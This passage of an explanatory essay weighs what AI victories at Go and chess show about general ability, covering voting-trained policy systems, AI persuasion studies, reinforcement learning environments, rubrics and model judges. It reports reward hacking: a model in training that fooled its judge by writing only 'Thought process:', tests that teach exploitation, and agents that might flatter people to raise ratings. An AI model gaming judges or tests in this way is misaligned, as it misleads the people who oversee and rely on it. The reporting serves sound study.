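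| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A method trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees with about an hour's training | 63.3% |

The AI's method rewarded people mainly for the fraction of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It beat every rival overall, so no voting cycle kept it from coming first. In the most unequal games, however, its 47.4% against the third method in the table was too close to call.

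The rival method, trained on self-interested players, paid mostly the three poorer players when the starting amounts were unequal. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. A policy that works on perfectly rational agents may therefore fail with people. This concern also applies to the AI Economist, whose agents were self-interested too. When everyone started with the same amount, the two methods were about equally popular.

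Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority and disadvantage a minority. They reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide which policies to implement. Their voters also had an unusually simple choice between two methods, each of which they had just tried for ten rounds, with no parties or campaigns. Voters in an election can't try each party's programme before choosing.

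### The Habermas Machine

Another approach is to look for something that people with different goals can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The researchers chose the objective they trained it on, which was to write statements that a group would endorse.

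Up to five people write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The program uses these rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. The participants criticise it, and the program revises it in the same way.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were less divided after using the AI, but not after discussions without a mediator.

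The simulated election used a ranked-choice rule, the Schulze method, which can select a winner even when preferences form a cycle. The tradeoff is that it violates Arrow's third condition, so adding or removing a losing statement can change the winner. An earlier version of the system could use other rules, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the least satisfied person. Choosing a rule is a political decision about how much protection a minority deserves. The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minorities extra weight.

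People may also agree on a paragraph more easily than on a budget, since endorsing a paragraph takes no money from anyone. In larger groups, a program that seeks endorsement might produce bland statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, then combining the groups' statements in stages, but this needs testing. The participants also never talked to each other directly, so they had little chance to build the trust they might need to carry out an agreement. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate.

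### Political skills with a score

Some political skills, such as forecasting, have a measurable result even though politics as a whole does not. A common measure of forecasting is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't.

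In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its tests had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081. The leading models had already overtaken the public, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. These figures are a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. But a government choosing between two policies needs to know what effects each would have, and it can check only the forecast for the one it adopts.

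In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make and break alliances in private conversations. Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Unlike people in politics, however, Diplomacy players all agree that the winner is whoever controls enough of the map.

Persuasion also gives quick results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that argued for the policy, and gave a new rating. The researchers compared the changes with those after a chat about something neutral:

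| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people mostly could not tell when claims were false.

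The AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign might therefore gain most by using AI shortly before an election, if it could get voters to talk to the AI for as long as these paid volunteers did, typically 14 minutes. The campaign's advantage would shrink if its rivals used the same system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then shift to the companies that supply these systems, which could decide which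 positions the systems argue for.

Skill at persuasion helps a politician pursue a goal but not choose one. It also makes votes a less reliable training objective than checkmate, which no move can redefine. Koster and colleagues' program could win votes only by dividing the coins in a way that people liked. A program that could also talk to the voters might win more votes by changing their opinions than by improving its policy.

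### Governing without a score

At a summit in India in February 2026, Hassabis said artificial general intelligence could be five to eight years away (IANS, *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth*, 2026). Such a system might predict the effects of a tax better than any finance minister, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh equality against output.

An optimist can reply that human politicians lack an agreed score too. They learn from history, argument and experience, and people still regard some of them as better at governing than others. Language models can learn from written records of all this, just as they learned to write essays without an exact measure of a good one. This suggests that AI could give useful political advice without an agreed score. It gives less reason to expect AI to surpass politicians by as much as AlphaGo Zero, which learned from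 clear results, surpassed human Go players.

People may accept a tax they dislike because they had a vote and can remove the government at the next election, not only because they think its politicians are skilled. Tacchetti and colleagues therefore describe training on votes as a limited version of democracy, which leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. If a program set taxes, taxpayers would need a way to challenge its decisions and replace it, however well it had performed in simulation.

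## Building game-like training environments for open-ended work

Zheng and colleagues built a small economy so that a program could practise setting taxes. Companies now build imitation workplaces for agents to practise in, on a much larger scale. This is the most practical reply to the sceptic, because a field may lack a simulator, quick trials and a score only because nobody has supplied them yet. An engineer can copy a firm's sales software, restore the copy after each mistake, run a thousand copies at once, and write a program that checks whether an agent changed the right record.

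### Training with verifiable rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called R1, which made famous a simple way of scoring such practice. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, on mathematics and programming problems with a *verifiable reward*, a score that an automatic check computes. After pretraining, DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of human reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

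Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, describe the method, which repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question whose answer the researchers know.
2. It writes several attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. It picks words at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A short program extracts each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
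4. Training makes the words in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

DeepSeek's method compares the attempts at a question with one another. The *advantage* of an attempt is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds half the time will get some attempts right and some wrong on 99% of questions, compared with only 8% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time. The tasks therefore have to be at a suitable difficulty for the model, and the model needs some skill before it starts, which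 usually comes from pretraining.

Unlike AlphaZero, which learns from every move, the model gets one score for the whole attempt, so a right answer gets the same score whether the reasoning before it was clear or muddled. But a pretrained model needs fewer attempts. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion adjustable numbers for about 4,000 rounds, each with 16 questions and eight attempts at each question. That comes to about half a million attempts, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess.

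Developers have since extended the method to tasks in which a model clicks, types, edits files and runs code for many steps before it gets a score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all of the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 to post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, because the two models share the same pretraining.

### Imitation software and invented companies

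A training environment for office work needs a copy of the software, realistic contents, a task and a way to score the result. ChinaTalk gives the example of a developer whose model makes ugly slides. The developer can pay a data company for a working imitation of PowerPoint and a marking scheme written by consultants and designers. For programming tasks, data companies buy records of real software projects, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes. They give the model the code as it was before a fix and test whether it can repair the bug.

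In many environments, a program checks the state the agent leaves behind. If the task is to move a meeting to Thursday and tell the five people invited, the program can look in the simulated calendar and mailbox to confirm that the meeting moved and the messages went out. It also has to confirm that nothing else changed, because otherwise an agent that moved every meeting to Thursday would pass.

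These environments can be elaborate. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which relays a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer invented by the company Turing. The fictional company has accounts, performance reviews, disputes and office gossip. Former lawyers and bankers write other scenarios, such as a wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 fictional documents.

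AI developers buy much of this work from outside. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says they outsource the copying of websites because it takes a great deal of routine engineering. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. ChinaTalk estimates that American firms sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, to Chinese laboratories. Smaller suppliers are growing too. Bespoke Labs has raised $40 million to train reliable AI agents (Dina, 2026). Halluminate, which has nine employees, builds environments for financial work, and its chief executive told Inc. Russia that its annualised revenue exceeds $50 million.

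Running the attempts also costs money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $15 per million. That comes to $480 each time a developer trains on the task, or $2,400 for five times. A single attempt costs $7.50, about as much as 150,000 of Ataraxos's training games of Stratego. Mechanize sells environments and uses the estimate to argue that developers should buy expensive ones. Developers presumably pay less than the list price for their own computing, and many tasks are shorter. At a third of the price and a fifth of the length, the 64 attempts would cost $32, still far more than 64 training games of Stratego.

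Environments also stop being useful for training once models learn to solve every task in them. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that the complexity of environments has to double every six to eight months. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and suppliers, who worried most about reward hacking and about keeping up quality while hiring more people to write tasks. OpenAI found faulty tests in public programming benchmarks, which suggests how hard it is to keep up quality. Faulty tests distort benchmark scores, and when used in training they can also teach the model to exploit them.

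### Rubrics and model judges

No short program can test whether a slide deck is persuasive. Developers can instead use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a second language model mark which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about medication, and −4 for inventing a dose. An answer that tells the person to call an ambulance but invents a dose scores 1 out of a possible 7.

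Breaking a judgement into parts seems to help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from Scale AI, compared training models with rubrics to training them with a judge that gave only an overall mark. The rubrics improved results by up to about 30% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. But HealthBench is also scored by a model judge using rubrics, so this is evidence that training on rubrics helps a model satisfy other rubrics, and it doesn't establish that patients would be better off.

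Some questions have a known answer that a simple program can't recognise, because people can word it in many ways. Zhou and colleagues compared two solutions. One uses a model to judge whether the answer matches. The other, their own, needs no judge. It takes the model's reasoning, attaches the known answer, and calculates how probable the model considers that answer:

reward = P(known answer | question, reasoning).

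If one line of reasoning makes the known answer 60% likely and another makes it 10% likely, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.1. The update is less noisy because the reward doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to write. The researchers tested both methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subject areas:

| Model size | Before training | Trained with a model judge | Trained with the probability reward |
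|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

These gains were large across subjects that include health, business and history, but they were uneven. With the probability reward, the largest model gained ten points in mathematics and six in law, where it reached only 37%. Training also used only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. The method therefore extends verifiable rewards to more kinds of exam question, but not to tasks with no single correct text, such as drafting a contract.

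A language model used as a judge can be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges often accepted an answer consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers discovered this when a model in training stopped answering questions and wrote only such openings, which the judge rewarded.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a more gradual failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained models to please a small judge and scored them with a larger one, which stood in for people's real preferences. As training went on, the larger judge's score followed roughly

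d × (α − β log d),

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants for each judge. The score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, even while the small judge's score keeps rising. Larger training judges gave better results. A developer can therefore gain a good deal from an imperfect judge by stopping in time, but needs some better measure to know when that is.

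### The Era of Experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose getting rewards from the world itself. The essay describes three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero learned in simulators with clear rewards. In the era of human data, language models learned from text, which gave them far more breadth but not the earlier programs' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the coming era of experience, agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

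Silver helped build AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, so his account of their limits is credible. He and Sutton write that agents of that era "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. They describe simulations as closed problems with one precisely defined reward, and reality as open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. Sceptics say much the same about games, but Silver and Sutton think agents can now cross the gap, because language models can already use computers and reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more in a formal proof system. Formal proofs can be checked exactly, so this example doesn't test whether agents can learn from ill-defined rewards.

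Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, to act directly on computers and instruments, and to plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. They also want *grounded rewards*, which measure what an action led to. If an expert approves a cake recipe after only reading it, the reward is ungrounded. It would be grounded if someone ate the cake and reported that it was good. An agent that depends on the expert's approval can't discover recipes the expert underrates. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to the commentators, who would presumably have rated it poorly.

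To let people direct such an agent, they suggest two levels of learning. In a simple version for someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be

R = w₁ × hours of sleep + w₂ × steps walked − w₃ × resting heart rate.

The agent learns to give advice that increases R, while the system adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ according to how satisfied the person is. For example, if the person injures a knee by walking too much and complains, the system can lower the weight on steps. Sensors supply thousands of readings, so a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning.

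This repairs some bad proxies, much as Nguyen recommends checking a step counter against how healthy one feels. But it works only if the person notices the problem in time and reports it honestly. An agent that can talk to the person might also raise the satisfaction rating through flattery. Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment with what people want is not guaranteed.

Grounded rewards can also be delayed and affected by luck. Profit is a grounded reward, but company strategy is still hard to learn from it. Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a reward for an agent working on climate change, but hardly any single action would visibly change the global reading. They acknowledge that real-world trials take time and say this could limit how fast AI improves itself.

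### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is now trying to prove the argument with a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which he left Google DeepMind to found in London (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). In April 2026 investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history according to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Those who joined later included three people who had worked on AlphaStar. The company has arranged to get computing power from Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

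The company's aim goes further than the essay. Sequoia Capital, one of its main investors, describes a system that will discover all knowledge from its own experience, with "no pre-training" and no imitation of people. As evidence, Huang and Lin point out in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that learning without human games raised DeepMind's Go program from a rating of about 3,700 to over 5,000. A gap of 1,300 points means the weaker player should win about one game in 1,800. The result is striking, but Go has exact rules and a definite winner. In a more complicated world, a program that begins with random actions may hardly ever reach a first reward.

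Press coverage up to September 2026 describes the company's money, staff and computers but reports no experimental results. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) noted in April that the company had no established product. Investors are relying largely on Silver's record, which is outstanding but comes mostly from games and formal mathematics.

Huang and Lin say the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton doubts that any such world can be enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks reality is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations as it goes. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this.

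### Does the skill carry over to messy work?

Some skill carries over between tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that their training improved performance in mathematics even without questions chosen for that purpose. It is less clear how far success on checkable tasks extends to ordinary work. In 2025, The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* called this perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning, since the reasoning models of the time were much better at mathematics but not necessarily at creative tasks.

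METR examined the question in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced its time horizons. METR scored many of its tasks for *messiness*, giving a task one point for each of 16 features it had. These included the possibility of an irreversible mistake, surroundings that changed while the agent worked, and instructions that left out how the work would be scored.

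After accounting for task length, agents' success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. However, agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks. Both results are limited evidence about much messier work, because the average task scored only about 3 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

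METR then compared automatic scores with human judgement. In August 2025 it reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions METR reviewed was ready to use. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Fixing a passing solution would have taken nearly half an hour on average, about a third of the time a person needed for the whole task. The code was still useful, but the pass rate overstated how much work the model had finished.

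In a larger study in March 2026, four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure accounts for the maintainers' strictness, which METR measured by having them also review human solutions that the projects had accepted, some of which they rejected. The AI systems had only one try, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what AI systems can do, and current models may well do better.

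Developers can apply the same remedy to part of this gap. They can add an automatic check for untidy formatting and a rubric for documentation, and train on those too. It is harder to foresee every fault an experienced maintainer would notice.

According to Inc. Russia, Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 finance tasks based on real company purchases, and the best averaged 51%. In one task, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, while the terms of the deal kept changing. Agents left out necessary changes or relied on outdated instructions. Halluminate sells environments meant to correct these weaknesses, so its choice of tasks may exaggerate them. The test is also an example of turning messy work into tasks with a score.

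### What people can and can't build

The features differ greatly in how much they cost to supply:

| Feature | How a builder can supply it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resets and many copies | Cheaply, by copying software | Real customers remember the last attempt |
| A list of actions | Cheaply, as clicks, keystrokes and commands | Some good plans need other people to agree |
| A check on facts | Cheaply, once someone has written the task well | The task may leave out something important |
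| A check on quality | At the cost of experts' time | The model may learn to please the judge |
| Reactions of other people | Roughly, with scripts or other models | Real rivals and customers do things nobody scripted |
| Consequences years later | Only by guessing them | The real answer takes years |
| An agreed goal | By choosing one | People who disagree still disagree |

The environments in the top rows are easy to build because much of the work is already on computers. An existing check can also make further goals easy to pursue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean could confirm that each shorter version was still a proof, and counting lines is trivial.

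For tasks further down the table, builders have to supply knowledge about the world that they may not have. Whoever writes the lawsuit for a simulated law firm also decides which argument is best. An agent can learn everything the writer knows about how judges react, and perhaps combine it with what other writers know, but it can't discover from the simulation that all the writers were wrong. Only results from real cases could correct them, and those arrive slowly and affect real people.

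Even in physics, learning from real results can be too dangerous. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion of whether a program could learn to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. One serious error would send the beam into the wall and melt the pipe. Silver, who took part, recommended using reinforcement learning where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them to avoid big ones. Physicists could at least let a program practise first on a simulated beam, because they understand well how magnets bend a proton's path, whereas nobody has equations that good for how voters will react to a tax.

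## What game victories show about general ability

Investors in Ineffable Intelligence are betting that a method that mastered Go will also work on many other problems. People made similar inferences before any program could play decent chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

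### From chess to thinking

The simplest version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Playing chess well requires thinking.
2. A machine can play chess well.
3. Therefore a machine can think.

The first premise is ambiguous. People probably do have to think to play chess well, but the argument needs the stronger claim that anything would have to. A person needs muscles to lift a piano, and a crane has none. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, saw the difficulty in 1950. He wrote that a chess machine would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow their idea of thinking, as Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

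Shannon described two kinds of chess program. One searches nearly every move to a limited depth, and the other considers only promising moves, as strong human players do. He preferred the second and expected the first to be slow and weak. But exhaustive programs were easy to write and improved as computers got faster, and by the 1970s programmers had almost abandoned the selective kind. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov.

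*The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) gives an example of how differently people and programs can solve the same problem. In a chess endgame, White's king can win a pawn by walking around a wall of other pawns. A person notices that Black's king must stay within eight particular squares to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen, so White can carry out the plan whatever Black's exact moves are. A 1974 thesis had used the position to argue that programs needed plans like this. When McCarthy had several leading programs try it in 1989, they all solved it by brute force within twenty seconds.

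McCarthy preferred a more modest argument, which he credited to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies because they can breed a generation in two weeks and keep thousands in a bottle, and because much of what they learn also holds for other animals. On this view, chess is useful if the mechanisms a program needs to play it are also needed for other tasks, which researchers have to check for each mechanism.

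By that standard, McCarthy thought computer chess had failed. In *AI as Sport* (1997), written after Deep Blue's victory, he compared the field to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing. He listed three habits of human players that programs would need for harder problems: ignoring unpromising moves, rejecting a move because a similar one had failed, and dividing a position into parts. He wrote that Go programs were weak because Go absolutely required the last of these.

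AlphaGo supports him on the first habit, since one of its networks picked out the plausible moves, but it had no separate procedure for dividing the board. An older program, GNU Go, had separate modules for invasions, capturing races and other parts of the game. Modern Descartes puts GNU Go at the 25th percentile of casual players and the programs that replaced it at the 90th. Those programs judged the whole board by playing random games to the end. Even an expert on AI could be wrong about which abilities a game requires, and so about what a victory would show.

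### Dreyfus and the first step

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that researchers kept basing forecasts on early successes. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost in 1960 to a ten-year-old beginner. Machine translation had followed the same course. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel observed that its pioneers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few left were very hard.

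Dreyfus later called this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a name he borrowed from Bar-Hillel. Someone who climbs a hill gets higher, but that doesn't give them reason to expect that they can reach the sky by climbing further. Success at one task is evidence about another only if the two require similar things, and the fact that both are difficult doesn't show that they do.

The objection is sound, but Dreyfus made confident forecasts of his own. He divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers could manage the first two, rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but could make only limited progress at the third, complex formal tasks such as chess and Go. He called the fourth, everyday language, "totally intractable". He also wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to MIT's program Mac Hack. The chess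 champion Simon had predicted arrived thirty years late, and computers now handle everyday language well. Dreyfus took a run of early failures as a sign that the limit was near, which is no safer than expecting to reach the goal soon after a run of successes.

Dreyfus has a partial defence, because he was thinking of programs made of explicit rules. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that recognising patterns might require a machine whose individual components had no simple, easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network, although he did not expect an ordinary digital computer to run one.

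Forecasting remained difficult even for people in the field. In 1996 Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best chess players. He admitted he had been wrong in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997).

### The program, the recipe and the pace

A victory at Go might be evidence for three different claims:

| What might carry over | The claim |
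|---|---|
| The trained program | A network that has learned Go can do other things |
| The training recipe | The same method, started afresh, can learn other things |
| The pace of progress | Other abilities may also go from weak to superhuman within a few years |

Hardly anyone defends the first claim for AlphaGo, and game-trained agents often fail after even slight changes to the game they trained on. Most of the argument is about the recipe.

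Shortly after AlphaGo's success, John Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, doubted in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that its approach would work even for other board games. He pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search was unusually effective in Go. AlphaZero removed this doubt when it mastered chess and shogi. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University raised a broader objection, telling ASU Now that few real tasks allow unlimited self-play in a perfect simulator.

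Kasparov was more careful than most about how widely the method applies. In a Science editorial, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, he called it a model for any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". Formal mathematics is such a field. On this reading, the victories provide good evidence about what the method can do in such fields but very little about what it can do elsewhere.

### The sceptics after AlphaGo

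Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, questioned whether AlphaGo Zero had started from nothing. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he noted that its designers had supplied the rules, the tree search and a type of network suited to patterns on a grid. Its success therefore didn't prove that learning could succeed without built-in knowledge. Marcus expected broader intelligence to need much more such knowledge, including basic ideas of objects, space and cause. MuZero later answered part of this objection by searching without being given the rules, though its designers still supplied the tree search.

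Chollet's objection, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), would apply even to a program that had started from nothing. Developers who can supply unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so skill alone tells us little about how well a system would learn something else. He proposed measuring the efficiency with which it acquires skill. Without its technical details, his definition is roughly

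intelligence = the average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (built-in knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at Go, one after five million games and the other after five thousand. The second is far more intelligent by this measure. Even someone who accepts the definition may doubt that it captures what matters in practice. A person's skill is lost when they die, but a developer can pay for a program's inefficient training once and then copy the result, so an employer might not care how many simulated years the program needed to learn its job.

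Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived Dreyfus's point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and the second is that what people find hard is also hard for machines. DeepMind had called Go one of the most challenging domains, and Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging. She cited Marcus's example of charades, a party game that children can play but that requires acting out ideas and guessing what other people mean. Chollet had told Quanta Magazine that games impress us partly because we are bad at them, and this applies to Go.

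Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed that idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think few real tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance as chess does. In many tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

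### The optimists

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which different firms would develop and sell to one another. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more. In October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed the new program as evidence for his side, for three reasons:

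1. It discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better without it.
2. One laboratory built it, with a simpler design than its predecessor's.
3. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them.

He conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, but argued that if Hanson were right about general systems, progress in narrow ones should not look like this.

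Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he saw no sign that this one was the last that a general system would need. He was asking about ability across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and average progress across those tasks had been slow.

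Later work on Go gave each of them some support. Other groups soon built programs like AlphaGo Zero, so its method did not depend on a secret, but DeepMind did not keep a long lead. Modern Descartes, whose author worked on one of these copies, describes countless bugs and a surprising amount of effort spent on tools to find them. A design that takes a page to describe may still need much of the complicated detail that Hanson had in mind.

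In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs over 70 years. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought two methods, search and learning, could grow without limit.

His two games are unusually favourable cases, because a simulator can use more computing power to generate more experience. In medicine, more processors would not produce more patients to learn from. Speech and vision are better evidence that the lesson extends beyond games, but progress there also depended on large collections of recordings and photographs, many of which people had labelled.

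In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the most ambitious claim, that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that has to find enough nuts needs to see, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with other squirrels. A designer would not need to supply each ability separately, because learning to achieve the one goal would produce them all.

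Critics doubted that one number could represent everything an agent should want. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that agents with conflicting goals need several rewards, so that people can see and change the balance between them. David Abel and colleagues had already proved, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express some goals. Suppose an agent should switch on exactly one of two lamps. If it gets a fixed reward for what it does with each lamp, the two right results (only the first lamp on, or only the second) together earn as much as the two wrong ones (both on, or both off), so no choice of rewards can make both right results better than both wrong ones. A designer can solve this by letting the reward for the second lamp depend on what the agent did with the first.

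A more serious problem is the amount of experience an agent would need, about which Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee. A squirrel has less to learn because it inherits the results of millions of years of evolution. Success at Go does not test their hypothesis, because winning never requires abilities such as remembering a face or keeping a promise.

### How far a victory should move a belief

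Probability theory gives a way to state what the two sides disagree about. Let H be the claim that AlphaGo Zero's recipe can lead to general ability. By *Bayes' theorem*,

odds of H after the victory = odds of H before × P(victory if H is true) / P(victory if H is false).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone gives H a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25. They think such a victory had a 90% chance of happening if H is true and a 60% chance if H is false. The ratio is 1.5, the new odds are 0.375, and the belief rises to about 27%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what does and doesn't matter:

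| Chance of the victory if H is true | Chance of the victory if H is false | Belief in H after the victory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |

The answer is the same in the first two rows, although the victory is ten times more surprising in the second, so surprise alone is not evidence of general ability. AlphaGo surprised nearly everyone, including Yudkowsky, who wrote that he would have lost money betting against its speed. Its victory is evidence of general ability only if it surprised people who doubted H more than people who believed it.

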